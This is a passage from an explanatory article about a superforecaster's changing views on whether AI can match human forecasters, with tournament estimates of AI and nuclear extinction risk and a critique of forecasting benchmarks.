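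He also described how AI could lead to nuclear war. If the United States seemed close to building a transformative AI, China might have a reason to stop it by force. AI could then help cause a nuclear catastrophe while still under human control, or even before anyone had finished building it. This makes it harder to rank the risk of AI against the risk of nuclear war, because the same disaster could count as either.

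He gave no probability for any of these dangers. Near the end of the interview, he said the writer Steven Pinker was roughly right that the world tends to get better. He expected this to continue, but he couldn't rule out a catastrophe caused by humans.

He was cautious about timelines but not dismissive. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had no past to extrapolate from and that it wasn't clear the term had a definite meaning. He discounted what the heads of AI companies said about it because they were trying to raise huge amounts of money, and he compared them to people selling cars. But an AI researcher had told him the night before that people at OpenAI were whispering that they were close. He thought existing models had systematic flaws that developers could probably patch quickly, for instance by having them reason step by step or take in more information at once. He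 saw a good chance of "a pretty impressive breakthrough" in the next three to five years (2028 to 2030).

Nobody can score that forecast because he didn't say what would count as a breakthrough. By August 2026 he was writing that AI could solve important open problems in mathematics. That may be the breakthrough, much earlier than he predicted, or he may have meant something larger.

He was right to discount company leaders' predictions for salesmanship, but only by a little. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Adding a year to their predictions would have worked better than ignoring them.

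### What other superforecasters thought

Other superforecasters had already made numerical forecasts of these dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar and the institute later described on the Effective Altruism Forum. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

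The tournament counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and as a catastrophe if at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. These were the median estimates for 2100, with the experts answering on their own fields:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
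| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 4% | 8% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of either outcome. De Neufville's platform used only whole numbers, so it would have recorded both of the superforecasters' extinction figures as zero.

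Dividing each group's median forecast for AI extinction by its median forecast for AI catastrophe gives a rough idea of where they disagreed. The superforecasters' figures imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' figures imply 25%. The two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that they barely converged after months of argument, and that they were furthest apart on AI.

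It isn't clear whether de Neufville was one of the 80, and even if he was, the medians wouldn't be his own view. He told Policy Prompt that for unprecedented things such as AGI, "maybe no one's good at doing that," although he wasn't talking about the tournament. If that's true, we can't tell from either group's record or expertise which group is right.

Both groups have since proved to have underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The tournament's superforecasters had also given only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Todd's comparison of other forecasts supports the same conclusion. This is a reason to trust the experts more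 about when powerful AI will arrive, but it is weaker evidence about what the AI will do then.

### "Not yet"

In 2020, de Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that humans were still better forecasters than AI. In October 2024 he published a post asking whether AI could compete with human forecasters, with the subtitle "It looks like not yet". Three months later he told Policy Prompt that even the top models struggled to match the best people because good forecasting takes a lot of judgment, so nobody can write down a brute-force calculation that always gets the right answer.

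De Neufville still held this opinion in July 2025, at least about social and political questions. He recalled a year later that he had suspected LLMs might be the wrong tool altogether, because they didn't seem good at producing insights of their own near the frontier of human knowledge.

Other evidence from the time supports him. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), published the same month, found that leading models might match the average person on a forecasting site but did worse than those whom Metaculus identified as superforecasters. The models also did worse when the prompt presented the question as part of a story, even though they had the same news articles. This suggests that they didn't understand the questions very well.

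The longest series of comparisons comes from Metaculus, which regularly sets its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
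| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, and for small gaps each point represents a difference of about 1% in the probability given to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Just after that result, the bots' worst in the series, de Neufville wrote that language models still couldn't forecast. The bots hadn't caught up with the professionals by then, so his view wasn't out of date. The questions differ from season to season, so the fall from −8.9 to −20 doesn't prove that the bots were getting worse, but they weren't closing the gap.

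### Why he changed his mind

In August 2026 he wrote that he hadn't thought AI forecasting agents were close to human performance the year before, but added, "I think they are close now." He gave two kinds of evidence and two reasons to think the improvement was real.

Part of the evidence came from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI forecasts of real events with those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans, meaning that the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. This was sooner than some had expected. The institute's earlier report on the benchmark, *How well can large language models predict the future*, noted that Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or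 two. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

The rest came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, with about fifty questions such as who will win the next election in Nepal. Preseen, the company de Neufville has been working with, came third in the spring 2026 cup. On August 20, with the summer cup still going, AI agents held five of the top ten places. The bot laertes led with about 661 points, and the best human had about 621.

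AI's work on open mathematics problems had removed de Neufville's old suspicion that LLMs couldn't produce new insights. That work is good evidence against the suspicion, but weaker evidence that AI understands politics, because a proof is right or wrong and the system can often check it along the way, while nobody can check an election forecast until the votes are counted.

His other reason was that he had changed his mind about forecasting as well as about AI. He still thought AI's judgment was generally worse than people's, since it lacks the feel for how things tend to go that comes from living. But he now thought judgment mattered less than he used to believe. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do the analysis, and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research. He reckoned that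 an LLM could do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

This reverses what he had told Policy Prompt 19 months earlier, when he explained that AI lagged because of the need for judgment. The reversal is plausible, since few people forecasting an Ethiopian election for fun will read the election board's files in Amharic, and somebody who has read them needs less intuition.

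He still saw flaws in the agents. They can't open some web pages that people can read, which he expected developers to fix fairly easily. They also sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make. He thought these problems would be harder to solve but probably not insurmountable, and pointed out that people have them too.

### How strict the tests were

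De Neufville warned that the tournaments were more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head contests, and that the results didn't prove AI agents were the equals of human forecasters. He was right to be careful. He thought it took about a hundred questions to identify a superforecaster, and a cup has about half that many. The leading bot was also only about 6% ahead of the leading human, so one or two surprising results could have changed the order.

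ForecastBench has a different weakness. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters hadn't answered any of the same questions, which the institute confirmed. Comparing their scores therefore requires estimating how hard each set of questions was, and an error in that estimate could easily hide a small human lead or create a false one.

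Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that many of the questions are about things like climate records, where a system can answer by extending a data series, rather than the novel political situations that clients ask about. It also raises the possibility that systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. When the testers showed GPT-4.5 these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that repeats the market price will score as well as the market without forecasting anything. However, GPT-4.5 is an older model, and its result doesn't show that the current leaders copy prices too.

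Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses in the case for AI forecasting. De Neufville has ties to both sides. He mentioned his connection with Preseen in the post, as he should have, because Preseen's third place was part of his evidence and he ended by recommending some of its forecasts.

The live contests at least avoid a problem that spoiled many earlier claims. Researchers often test a model by asking it to "forecast" events that have already happened, and information about the result can leak into what it reads. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a test on 177 old Metaculus questions in which an LLM beat the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. Before the researchers rescaled its probabilities, the LLM had scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

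Since August, the best new evidence has been the comparison with Metaculus professionals, which is closer to the strict test that de Neufville wanted. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the spring season in September, and the summer results followed on December 1. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question. If the two sides were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That figure implies that the true gap could plausibly be six points or so in either direction. This rules out a human lead like the one in 2025, but either side could still be slightly better.

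The summer results also show that only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten had done in 2024. Among individuals, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in the spring.

Good Judgment distinguishes Metaculus's professionals from its own superforecasters, so it may not accept even this as a proper match. The distinction should matter less to de Neufville, who has said that many Metaculus forecasters are just as good. "Close" still seems the right word for the results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. The team results fit the claim that they equal it, but four professionals still beat every individual bot.

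### From better forecasts to the risk of extinction

De Neufville thought the harder problem might now be how to use the forecasts. He had told Policy Prompt that a policymaker who hears that a country has an 8% chance of a coup may not know whether that is high. Decision-makers need to know why something might happen and what would make it less likely. He hoped that AI could answer those questions in detail because it is fast and cheap.

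Some of them are difficult for reasons that speed won't fix. His example was a government deciding whether to require masks in a pandemic. If it asks forecasters how many people will die with a mask rule and how many without one, good forecasters will probably predict more deaths with the rule, because they expect a government to impose it only if the pandemic is bad. The government wants to know what the rule would do if everything else stayed the same, but nobody can score that forecast, because only one of the two cases ever happens. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the things that researchers still have to test AI on. A question about whether some safety law would make an AI catastrophe less likely has the same difficulty, since governments may pass such laws only when AI already looks dangerous.

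The strengths that changed his mind are also poorly suited to predicting an AI catastrophe. He was impressed that an agent could base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. An agent could still research the separate steps far more thoroughly than a person could. It would then have to use judgment to put them together, and he thinks AI has worse judgment than people.

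A higher opinion of AI's abilities is not by itself a higher estimate of the risk of extinction. The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how the two might be connected. In a survey afterwards, its superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy just as profoundly. Suppose that their whole 0.38% risk of extinction depends on AGI arriving. The risk if it does arrive is then

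0.38% ÷ 0.13 ≈ 2.9%

So a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming, and changed nothing else, would raise the estimate nearly eightfold, to about the experts' 3%. The true increase would be smaller, because the 13% leaves out the chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. Someone who learns that AI is more capable may well change other beliefs too, and might decide that capable AI is harder to control or that it will help people spot trouble earlier. De Neufville's August 2026 post covers how well AI can forecast but doesn't discuss whether it might cause a catastrophe.
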